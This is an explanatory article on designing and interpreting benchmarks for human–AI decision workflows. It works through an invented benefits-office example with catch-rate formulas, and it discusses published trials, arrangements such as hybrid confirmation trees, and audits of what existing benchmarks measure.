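# Benchmarks for human–AI workflows in consequential decisions: design, reproducibility and what the results show

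## What is tested when a person and an AI decide together?

In a human–AI workflow, a person makes decisions with the help of an AI system. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked suspicious spots, or a bank analyst edits a credit memo that a language model drafted. The quality of the decisions depends on the software, the screen that presents its output, the person's judgement, the time available and the rules about who reviews what. Benchmarks for such workflows try to test all of this together, which is a fairly recent aim. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes the older convention, in which machine-learning researchers treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. The paper calls for evaluators to test human–AI teams as well, and to count the person as part of the system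 under test.

In an example with invented figures, caseworkers at a benefits office decide claims with an AI system that recommends granting or denying each one. The AI wrongly recommends denial for 5% of eligible claims. Caseworkers wrongly deny 0.5% of the eligible claims that the AI correctly recommends granting. The office allows at most 2% of eligible claims to be wrongly denied.

### The composition and its vocabulary

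A *composition*, or workflow in everyday language, is everything that jointly produces the office's decisions, with each part specified: the caseworkers, the AI system, the interface, the instructions and the review steps. If the office switches to a newer model or has a supervisor sign every denial, it has a different composition, even if the staff wouldn't think much had changed.

*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a scheme for evaluating generative AI inside firms that was piloted in a global bank, gives the nearest formal definition of what is tested. It defines the system under test as σ = ⟨M, P, Φ, U, Γ, H⟩, where M is the model with its sampling settings, P the prompts and policies, Φ the retrieval and memory, U the tools and permissions, Γ the guardrails, verification and logging, and H the human roles, checkpoints and escalation rules. Evaluators freeze the whole tuple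 for the run, and any later change to it triggers a new evaluation. The tuple includes H so that two deployments of one model with different review designs count as two systems. However, it has no separate place for the interface, and H covers roles but not who fills them, omissions that would both matter for a benefits office.

Testers cannot control every part of a human–AI workflow. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring enterprise AI, defines its test object as the complete served system, including the provider's route for delivering the model. Because the provider's internals can change without notice, the protocol counts them as part of the named system rather than treating them as fixed.

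A use is *consequential* when a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or rights, as in decisions on benefit claims. Ali and colleagues grade the stakes from C1 (internal and reversible) to C4 (regulatory, customer or financial harm), and the system's autonomy from A0 (answering questions) to A4 (acting on systems with review afterwards). The required level of evaluation is the average of the two numbers, rounded up: E = ⌈(a + c)/2⌉. A tool that only drafts (a = 1) for decisions that can harm customers (c = 4) needs level 3 of 4, which calls for repeated attempts at each task and full logging. The formula is meant to stop firms from under-testing a tool because it "only drafts". But it never requires level 4, which adds adversarial tests, independent validation and monitoring in production, for any system below a multi-step agent (A3), however serious the decisions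 it informs. This looks too lenient for an AI that advises on decisions about people's income.

A *requirement* is a measurable condition with a threshold that the evaluators fix before the test, such as the office's 2% ceiling on wrongful denial. Fixing the threshold beforehand matters because internal teams often set theirs after seeing the results, as Ali and colleagues complain.

A *scenario* is a test case together with the working conditions in which someone handles it, so the same claim file is one scenario on a quiet morning and another at the end of a full day with forty claims waiting. The *protocol* is the written plan that fixes the cases, participants, conditions, measures, analysis and pass rule. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) refers to SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for clinical trial protocols, which requires investigators to specify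 in advance the AI system's intended use, its input data, the human–AI interface and a plan for handling model updates.

### One function, several ways to divide it

Driver assistance shows why the definition should include the arrangement between person and AI. To keep a car in its lane, the system can warn the driver when the car drifts and leave the steering to them, steer back by itself, or do all the driving while the person monitors. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) uses cases like these to argue that the architecture of a human–AI system is a choice about who performs which function and how the person and the AI relate.

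Cars with identical lane-detection software need very different tests depending on how the software and the driver share the work. With a warning system, the evaluator has to find out whether drivers notice the alarm and correct in time; even a superb detector is useless if drivers have learned from its false alarms to ignore it. If the car steers itself back, the evaluator has to check whether the correction is right and whether the driver lets it happen. If the driver only monitors the car, the evaluator faces the harder problem of finding out whether a person who has had nothing to do for forty minutes can take over within seconds. A good result for one arrangement is weak evidence about the others. Kulveit and colleagues add that a self-driving system still needs rigorous testing on its own, since that addresses a different question.

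Singh and Szajnfarber also ran a simulation to see how much the division of work matters. A drone films the roads ahead of an unmanned vehicle that must cross a mined area. A human or an AI classifies each road as clear or not, and one of them picks the route. The AI is faster than the human but less consistent, because its performance varies widely with the terrain. In one arrangement the human had to approve the AI's classifications, in another the AI could overrule the human when it was sufficiently more confident, and in a third each handled the terrain that suited it. Changing only the human's role significantly changed the results, even though technical performance stayed constant. The results of the mixed arrangements did not simply fall between the human-only and AI-only baselines. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines the same also considerably shifted the relative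 performance of some arrangements.

However, the simulation used rules in place of real people. One rule lowered the simulated person's required level of AI confidence after each correct AI decision and raised it by 20% after an explosion. The study therefore shows that the division of work can matter a great deal in such a model, but not how much it matters with real operators.

The benefits office must likewise choose whether its caseworkers see the recommendation before they open the file or only after they have noted their own provisional decision. To learn which is better, the office would have to compare the two with the same AI and similar claims. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives a stricter version of this rule for research teams. To credit an improvement to an added critic, a team should compare the arrangement with and without the critic, using the same model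 and a comparable total computing budget that includes the critic's own use.

### Benchmarks, trials, audits and monitoring

A *benchmark* is a reusable test that others can run. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) describes it as something people build once and rerun after every change, whether the target is a single model call, a whole workflow or an agent. Many writers use the word more narrowly. The glossary of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines a benchmark evaluation as one that checks model outputs against a fixed test set, typically by machine and without human subjects. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published with a draft guideline in January 2026, covers automated evaluations and states that they cannot meet every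 evaluation objective.

A benchmark for compositions needs the broader sense of the term, so it cannot be reused in full. An outside team can reuse the scenarios, materials, protocol and scoring, but it has to recruit its own participants, who will differ from the previous ones. Recruitment also makes these tests slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues reserve them mainly for systems close to deployment and use cheaper methods for earlier screening.

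*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) provides a scale from 0 to 2 for how fully a benchmark includes a workflow. A benchmark that scores isolated outputs gets 0. One that includes tool use or a task workflow, but does not seriously evaluate responsibility and review, gets 1. A benchmark gets 2 if policy constraints, review structure or limits of authority help determine what counts as success. In the benefits office, a level 2 test would mark a correct denial as a failure if the caseworker lacked the authority to issue it.

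A trial becomes a benchmark when it has a protocol that other people can run. *Evaluating human-AI workflows for field research in viticulture* (2026) reports on two live workflows, one of which produced a model for forecasting red leaf in vineyards. The team lacked the time and labour to have people build a rival model without AI, so it checked the forecasts against independent scouting records from 2025 and compared the modelling decisions with published research. This is sensible evidence about one project, but nobody else can run the same test on a different workflow and compare the scores. A benchmark is not necessarily more rigorous than a one-off trial. A randomised trial, which assigns people by lot to work with or without the AI, can give much stronger evidence about the AI's effect than a sloppy benchmark, though a well-made benchmark may also use random assignment.

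An *audit* examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against rules such as a law or an internal policy. An auditor may accept a benchmark result as evidence but will usually want other things too, such as records of who had authority to approve the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes audits before deployment from continuous ones after it, and notes that the EU's AI Act requires both. Usage varies here too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) contrasts "evaluations" before deployment with "auditing" after it.

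*Live monitoring* follows real decisions after a human–AI workflow is deployed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), whose main example is automated driving, argues that a benchmark is valuable because it specifies its population, task and measurement procedure. After deployment, users, environments and ways of failing all change, so monitoring catches problems that no benchmark anticipated. It also misses errors that a benchmark would catch. If the office wrongly denies an eligible claimant who never appeals, its records look the same as they would for a correct denial. Benchmark testers would catch the error because they know the right answer to the claim beforehand.

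### What "admissible" means

A composition is *admissible* when it meets every requirement that its evaluators declared in advance, for a stated use and under stated conditions. The judgement is pass or fail, whereas a ranking of models orders them without showing whether any is good enough. The top-ranked model can be part of a composition that fails, while a cheaper model with better review passes. A verdict on housing claims, with ten minutes allowed for each, does not extend to disability claims or to a five-minute limit.

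This is a working definition, because no accepted standard provides one. The more basic terms are also unsettled. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and NIST lists its planned proposal for a standard on these activities as a draft outline. Three works from 2026 use "admissible" or a similar term, but each applies it to something different.

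In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) evaluates policies, which are rules that map what a decision-maker knows to an action. The decision-maker may be a machine or a human and a machine together. Duffey simulates a policy over many possible futures and calls it admissible only if the estimated probability of violating a constraint is at most ε and the estimated tail risk is at most κ. In his example, tail risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of futures.

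The example compares an aggressive policy with a cautious one over 20 steps. At each step, conditions have a 2% chance of turning adverse, and once they do, they stay adverse. In normal conditions, the aggressive policy gains 1.2 per step and the cautious one gains 1.0. In adverse conditions, both lose 2 per step, and the aggressive policy loses an extra 10 at the step when conditions change. A total of −40 or lower violates the constraint. The average totals are similar, at 8.75 for the aggressive policy and 8.87 for the cautious one. But the aggressive policy violates the constraint if conditions turn adverse at any of the first four steps, while the cautious one does so only if they turn at the first. In 200,000 simulated runs, the violation rates were about 7.8% and 2%, respectively. If the maximum allowed probability of a violation, ε, is between those rates, only the cautious policy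 is acceptable.

Duffey argues that the tolerances are institutional decisions, not objective truths, and that a human approval step should be credited only for its effect on outcomes. Both points apply to compositions too. However, his method is meant for continuous monitoring after deployment, while a benchmark evaluates performance at one date. His example also includes no people.

*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) describes a "Right-to-Act" protocol that checks each proposed action just before execution against a list of yes-or-no conditions, which might concern authority, reversibility or sufficient context. If every condition holds, the action goes ahead. If one fails, the system defers, escalates or asks for more information, no matter how strong the case for acting is otherwise. In the paper's case study, an AI proposes to disable a user's account. Automated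 flags, resemblance to known abuse, model confidence and the account's history all favour suspension, and an ordinary risk score would allow it. But the protocol blocks immediate suspension because nobody has verified the context, and the signals might come from a compromised device or coordinated false reports.

Lavi uses "legitimacy" and "feasible region" for what others might call admissibility. His check runs once per action and gives no error rate, and he leaves each field to choose the conditions. Poorly chosen conditions would consistently let bad decisions through. A benefits office could build such a check into its composition, and a benchmark would then test the check along with everything else.

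Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divides workflows into units, each small enough for one kind of assurance to fit. Each unit has a record of its requirement, how AI takes part, what happens if the AI's output is not accepted, and which obligations need evidence. The record is READY if every obligation has adequate evidence and NOT READY otherwise, and AI may take part only when it is READY. A gate then determines whether to "admit" a particular AI output as the unit's deliverable. The gate may be a deterministic check, a statistically calibrated threshold or an authorised person. Where people decide, Tan separates *assist*, in which the AI advises and the person produces the decision, from *adjudicate*, in which the AI drafts and the person accepts or revises. A caseworker who writes each decision with the AI's recommendation in view is in *assist* mode, but may move to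 *adjudicate* without noticing if they start signing decisions the AI has already written.

Tan tried the framework on a 17-unit structural analysis of an aircraft wing spar. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 deterministic checks at the first attempt. Some later stress results looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the computation had converged, so those criteria went to an engineer for judgement. This happened even though every unit's obligations had been satisfied before the run. A READY status therefore means that a unit may operate, but does not predict its results.

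Tan makes no claim about whether the workflow as a whole is dependable, and the framework has no rule for combining unit records into one verdict. For units that rest on human judgement, the framework guarantees only that an authorised person made or accepted the decision and that the record shows what the AI contributed. Whether the person was right is a separate, empirical question. The benefits office could hold a READY record for every step and still wrongly deny more than 2% of eligible claims.

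## Why does a good model score not settle whether the workflow is acceptable?

Suppose the invented benefits office tests its AI alone and finds that it wrongly recommends denying 5% of eligible claims. To work out how many eligible claimants lose their benefit, the office needs two more numbers about what the caseworkers do.

An eligible claim can end in a wrongful denial by two routes. Either the AI recommends denial and the caseworker lets the error stand, or the AI correctly recommends granting and the caseworker denies the claim anyway. Let *e* be the AI's error rate on eligible claims, *c* the *catch rate* (the share of wrong AI outputs that caseworkers correct) and *o* the rate at which caseworkers wrongly override correct recommendations. The AI errs on a share e of the claims and caseworkers miss 1 − c of those errors. The AI is right on the remaining 1 − e, and caseworkers spoil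 a share o of these. The rate of wrongful denial is therefore

W = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

With e = 5% and o = 0.5%, the second term is a little under 0.5%. If caseworkers catch 80% of the AI's errors, the first term is 1% and W is about 1.5%, which is below the office's 2% ceiling. If they catch only half, the first term is 2.5% and W is about 3.0%, so the workflow fails. The model and its score are the same in both cases. To stay within the ceiling, caseworkers must catch at least about 70% of the AI's errors.

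A better model can even cause a workflow that passed to fail. Suppose the office buys a model that errs on only 3% of eligible claims. Because caseworkers now see fewer mistakes, they check less carefully and catch 40% of the errors instead of 80%. Wrongful denials rise from about 1.5% to 2.3%. The model's score doesn't measure how much less carefully caseworkers would check, so that has to be tested separately.

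### Trials with real people

Some trials have measured the gap between a model's own score and the results of the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which mostly meant a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group produced 600 responses.

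When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

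The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full text, partly because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Participants then struggled to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in the final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing among the suggestions at random.

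The ranking of the models also changed between stages. Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when working alone but mentioned them most often in conversation, and its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions. The margins of error overlap, so this may be partly chance, but someone choosing a model for the public could not safely have relied on how the models ranked when working alone.

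Exam scores were no better a guide. The researchers took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. (Language models playing the patients also did better than the real participants.)

The models scored 94.9% when given a complete case description that doctors had helped to write. A patient at home has no such description and has to notice the symptoms, decide which of them matter and type them in. The gap therefore clearly shows that the model's score leaves out part of the task, but it doesn't show that people disregarded advice that accurate, since most of them never received it. The participants were also not ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider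 it unclear whether their users would benefit.

The users in the Bean trial were laypeople, but Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested researchers on work close to their own. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science article. The teams had to reproduce selected results from the original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose further tests of the findings. Some teams used no AI, and others used ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, people uploaded the files and carried out ChatGPT's instructions, but they were not allowed to read the article or inspect the data and code themselves.

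| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted and AI-led teams had the same tool, but their reproduction rates differed by 54 percentage points because of what people were allowed to do with it. The comparison between the human-only and AI-assisted teams is more worrying for anyone planning to add AI to a review process. ChatGPT did not harm reproduction, but the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors, which are errors that could affect an article's claims. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), though the difference in minor errors may well be. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but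 their measured times did not differ significantly from those of the human-only teams.

These results also come from the ChatGPT models of 2024, so the 37% doesn't show how much a current model would reproduce. Brodeur and colleagues add that skilled coders may have tried harder when they had no AI to share the responsibility with. That would bias the comparison as a measure of the tool, but the same change in effort would affect the work of an office that introduces an AI.

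Before these trials, the usual reference was a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. It found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The newer results do not follow that pattern. In the health trial, the models alone were best at naming conditions, and people using them did worse than people without them. In the reproduction study, the teams that left most to the AI did worst, and adding AI to a human team brought no measurable gain. Brodeur and colleagues describe the wider literature as mixed and dependent on the task. An evaluator who has only the model's score therefore cannot work out the workflow's score by applying a standard discount for human use.

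### The same AI answers in a different arrangement

The accuracy of the final decisions can change even when the AI's answers stay the same. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using an AI's judgements, using 10 datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether someone would be rearrested. Usually, a person sees the AI's advice and then makes the decision. In the alternative, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, the person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, that judgement becomes the decision, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

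If people and the AI err independently, and each person is right with probability p_H and the AI with probability p_AI, the tree's accuracy is

p_H·p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)p_H + (1 − p_H)p_AI·p_H

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it. The tree was more accurate than ordinary advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the datasets were pooled.

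The tree changes the order of judgement, but it also brings in a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra opinion rather than the order. Berger and colleagues also calculated the tree's results by recombining decisions that people had already made without AI, rather than by having people work in the tree. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might behave differently.

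For consequential uses, the breakdown by type of error matters more than the average. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who disagreed with it kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tree is therefore more accurate overall because the AI is usually right, but it is about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice on the cases the AI gets wrong.

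In the benefits office example, such a tree would lower both the catch rate and the rate of wrongful overrides. Whether wrongful denials then rise or fall depends on how common the AI's errors are, and can't be determined from overall accuracy alone. The office could adopt the more accurate arrangement and exceed a ceiling on wrongful denials that it had previously met.

The tie-breaker's competence also matters. In 16 versions of the tasks, the AI explained its advice. The tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of these and less accurate in three. All three involved detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone scored 51.1%, barely better than chance.

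In November 2025, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues reported user studies of similar arrangements in four areas of medicine in *Five Degrees of Separation*. Consulting a second human when the first disagreed with the AI gave the highest accuracy for MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%). For electrocardiograms, ordinary AI advice did best, at 82%. They concluded that no single arrangement is best everywhere.

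### Does a second checker multiply safety?

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that model scores also mislead in the opposite direction, by making AI look more dangerous than it is. Its example is LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models can identify hazards in scientific laboratories. No model scored above 70% at spotting hazards, so the LabSafety Bench paper concluded that current models are unsafe for laboratory use. Radpour objects that nobody works in a laboratory with only an AI to look out for danger. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, only 6% (20% × 30%) go unnoticed by both, so a mediocre AI would cut the missed hazards by more than two thirds. For a tired researcher who misses half the hazards, the same AI would reduce the share missed to 15%.

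The multiplication works only if the misses are independent and the researcher acts on every correct prompt. Under those conditions the logic is sound, and safety engineers have long used it to justify layers of imperfect protection. Radpour names both conditions but doesn't calculate what happens when they fail.

Independence is doubtful because a hazard that is hard for the AI to recognise may be hard for a person too. If h and m are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of hazards that both miss is

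hm + ρ√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m))

With ρ = 0.3 this gives 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.183, or about 11.5%, nearly double the original 6%. The other condition fails when people ignore prompts. If the researcher acts on only half of the correct prompts, the workflow still misses half of the hazards that only the AI caught.

| | Researcher acts on every correct prompt | Researcher acts on half |
|---|---|---|
| Misses independent | 6% | 13% |
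| Correlation of 0.3 | 11.5% | 15.7% |

The correlation of 0.3 is only illustrative, but Berger and colleagues' results suggest that some correlation between human and AI errors is normal. Their tie-breakers never saw the AI's answer, yet they made the same mistake in 53% of the disagreements in which the AI was wrong. Showing people the AI's answer first could increase the correlation. Radpour considers uncritical deference to wrong outputs the most dangerous case.

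Even so, every figure in the table is below the 20% that the researcher misses alone, which supports Radpour. The benefit would also survive a fair amount of complacency. If the misses are independent and the researcher heeds every prompt, the researcher's own miss rate would have to rise from 20% to 67% before the pair did worse than the researcher originally did alone. A weak AI can therefore be worth having, and a benchmark that rejects it on its solo score may be wrong. Its value is uncertain by a factor of two or more until someone tests it with people. Radpour also treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience, which seems too generous. People learn to ignore a warning system that is often wrong, so each false alarm can move the office or laboratory towards the right-hand column of the table.

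The formula for the benefits office has the same structure, since e(1 − c) is also the chance that the AI errs and the person misses it. It doesn't require the AI's and the person's errors to be independent, because c is the catch rate on claims the AI gets wrong. The office can therefore learn c only from those claims. If it tested caseworkers on ordinary claims, found that they were right 90% of the time and used 90% as the catch rate, it would be assuming independence without noticing.

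### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

A formal result in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) also bears on testing the parts separately. The paper represents a system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules. Under each rule, a system that has every capability in a particular group also gains another. Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives the *closure* of the set, which is everything the system can eventually do. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

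Spera proves that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. The proof needs three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and the rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f. One agent has only u₁ and another has only u₂, so neither can reach f alone, but together they can. He concedes that the mathematics is not new and presents its application to AI agents as the contribution. He also examined logs of software agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% of the tasks had a step that needs several capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless.

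Spera allows a capability to be a "human-assisted process", so the theorem can cover a person in a limited way. For example, the benefits office's AI might be able to read claimants' medical notes but not issue decisions, while only caseworkers, who cannot see the notes, can issue them. If the law forbids denying claims on the basis of those notes, neither the AI nor a caseworker could do so alone. But if the AI mentions the notes in its recommendation, a caseworker could deny a claim because of them. Checking the AI's permissions and the caseworkers' permissions separately would not reveal this problem.

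The theorem helps little with the problems that the trials found. In Spera's model, a capability is either present or absent, and a system that gains one keeps it. But a caseworker's ability to spot an error varies with workload, fatigue and trust in the machine, and the model cannot represent a catch rate. It also implies that adding a part can never make an unsafe system safe, because the system can still reach whatever it could reach before. Yet human review is meant to make an unsafe system safe. With e = 5%, the benefits office's AI would break the 2% ceiling if it decided claims alone, but caseworkers who catch 80% of its errors bring the combined error rate below the ceiling. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to infer the safety of the whole from that of its parts, but it is little help in estimating the safety of a composition that includes people.

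### What existing benchmarks leave out

Published benchmarks could measure whether an AI's output makes its errors easy to catch, and *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* audits whether they do. It scores benchmarks from 0 to 2 on eight properties, including how realistic the workflow is and whether they test a model's handling of unclear requests. Two trained coders independently scored 16 benchmarks and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1).

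All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for verification support because none of them tests whether an output helps the user to check it, for instance by citing evidence or signalling uncertainty. An AI would therefore lose no points for making its mistakes impossible to spot. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while following a company's policies, got even partial credit for the user's control over how the system reaches its answer. Four benchmarks seriously tested some aspect of interaction, but each covered a different one. For example, only CURATe tests whether a model adapts to information about a particular user, and only Common Ground seriously tests how the work of correcting misunderstandings is divided between the user and the system.

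Collecting data from real users does not fix this by itself. Chatbot Arena, in which people chat with models and vote for the better reply, earned partial credit on four of the eight properties. Arena-Hard, whose prompts were filtered from Chatbot Arena, kept that credit on only one. WildBench draws on more than a million logged conversations but still grades single responses against a checklist.

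The paper acknowledges that another rubric would have produced a different audit. It would also be unfair to fault a test of factual accuracy for not testing something else. The audit is strong evidence of what those 16 benchmarks measure, but it can't show that nobody measures what they leave out, since firms may do so privately.

A further experiment tested whether instructions alone could add verification support. Three models ran under four sets of instructions, and coders scored the 180 resulting transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced them. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 whatever its instructions, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest with no special instructions. An office that switches models could therefore lose a safeguard even if it keeps the same interface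 and instructions. However, no user tried to catch an error with the help of these answers, so the effect on the catch rate remains unknown.

### What a model test is good for

Model tests are still useful. They are cheap and easy to repeat, and they let developers compare systems on equal terms, whereas the health trial needed 1,298 people to test three models on ten scenarios. The audit acknowledges these advantages and objects only to treating the score as evidence about deployment.

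The formula for the benefits office shows how far a model score can go. Keeping o at 0.5% and the ceiling at 2%, one can solve for the lowest catch rate that would let the composition pass:

| AI's error rate on eligible claims | Catch rate needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | 92% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 3% | 50% |
| 1% | none |

If a candidate model errs on 20% of eligible claims, caseworkers would need to consistently catch more than nine in ten of those errors, so the office can reasonably reject the model without testing it with people. If the model errs on only 1%, the workflow passes even if caseworkers catch none of the errors, provided that they don't override many correct recommendations. The office still needs a test with people to measure how often they do that. Between these extremes, the office can use the model's score only to work out what share of errors its caseworkers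 would have to catch.

Human review can make things worse when the model is very accurate. Review reduces wrongful denials only if caseworkers correct more errors than they introduce. That requires ec > (1 − e)o, where e is the share of eligible claims the AI wrongly recommends denying, c is the share of those errors caseworkers catch, and o is the share of correct recommendations they override. If the AI is wrong on 0.5% of eligible claims, and caseworkers catch half of those errors but override 0.5% of the correct recommendations, wrongful denials rise from 0.5% with the AI alone to about 0.75% with review. Caseworkers would have to catch 99.5% of the AI's errors to keep wrongful denials at 0.5%.

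Bean and colleagues cite two studies with similar results for doctors. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, a language model only marginally improved physicians' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who had its help. These doctors did not have to describe the case to the AI, or at least not as much as the patients in the health trial did, so the AI's solo score is harder to dismiss as unattainable in practice.

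Berger and colleagues give two reasons besides accuracy to keep a person involved: a human expert can be held legally and ethically accountable, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes applications. The office could keep its caseworkers but change what they review. If they reviewed only recommended denials, they could no longer overturn correct grants, so o would fall to zero. In the example with the very accurate model, catching half of the errors would then reduce wrongful denials to 0.25%, half the AI's own rate. But nobody would check the claims that the AI wrongly recommends granting, and a requirement that covers only eligible claimants would not measure how many such claims there were.

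## What must a workflow achieve to pass, and compared with what?

The 2% ceiling covers only wrongful denials of eligible claims. Before running a test, the benefits office also has to decide which other results count and whether the workflow must beat the way caseworkers decide claims today.

### Measures that come from logs

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) groups measures of human–AI decisions into four families: outcomes, reliance on the AI, harm, and learning over time. Evaluators can compute most of these measures from a log that holds, for each case, the right answer, the person's initial decision, the AI's recommendation and the person's final decision. Suppose the invented office tests its workflow on 4,000 eligible claims. Caseworkers record an initial decision, look at the AI's recommendation and then make a final decision, changing their minds only to agree with the AI.

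| | AI correctly recommends granting | AI wrongly recommends denial | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible claims | 3,800 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Wrong provisional decisions | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Wrong final decisions | 19 | 40 | 59 |

The final decisions are wrong for about 1.5% of the claims, compared with 4% of the provisional decisions and 5% of the AI's recommendations. Lee calls these differences *team gain*. He also defines *regret*, the share of cases in which the person's first decision or the AI is right but the final decision is wrong. The caseworker and the AI are both wrong on 30 claims, so 29 of the 59 final errors count as regret, a rate of 0.7%. A better workflow with the same people and AI could remove those 29 errors, but probably not the other 30.

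*Over-reliance* is the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers accept, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. The catch rate is the remaining 80%. *Under-reliance* is the share of correct recommendations that they reject, here 19 out of 3,800, or 0.5%. Lee's version of the catch rate counts rejections of wrong recommendations. When caseworkers can only grant or deny a claim, every such rejection also corrects the error. If they could also grant part of a claim, they might reject the AI's error and make a different one, so the office would have to count corrections instead.

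Lee calculates the *reliance slope* by subtracting over-reliance from the rate at which people accept correct advice. Here it is 79.5 percentage points. A caseworker who accepted all the advice, or who decided by tossing a coin, would score zero.

The harm measures count decisions that changed. Caseworkers abandoned a correct provisional decision on 10 claims (*AI-harm*) and corrected a wrong one on 111 (*AI-help*). They accepted 40 wrong recommendations but would have denied 30 of those claims anyway, so blaming the AI for all 40 would overstate its harm fourfold. Lee also counts cases that nobody escalated although the rules required it, and *near-misses*, which are high-risk cases where the AI was wrong but the final decision was right.

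Lee's formula for AI-harm is algebraically the same as his formula for "changed-to-wrong", which he lists under reliance, so reporting both adds nothing. The formula also leaves out what the AI recommended, so if a caseworker drops a correct decision that the AI agreed with, that still counts as AI-harm. Adding the condition that the AI was wrong would fix this.

AI-harm is also difficult to measure in practice because caseworkers must make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. This changes the workflow, since they may treat the advice differently once they have committed to an answer. If the office plans to show the recommendation first, it could instead compare its caseworkers with a randomly chosen group working without AI. In the example, that comparison would show 101 fewer errors, but it would not reveal the 10 claimants who lost out because of the AI.

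To measure learning over time, evaluators can compare the reliance slope between sessions or between versions of the model. Kulveit and colleagues would also test people without AI before and after they work with it, which could reveal whether their own skills improve or decline. Lee's *calibration gap*, the average distance between a person's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is less useful because overconfidence can improve the score. A caseworker who says "80% sure" every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet has a gap of 0.32. Claiming certainty every time would lower the gap to 0.20. It is better to group decisions by stated confidence and check how many in each group were right.

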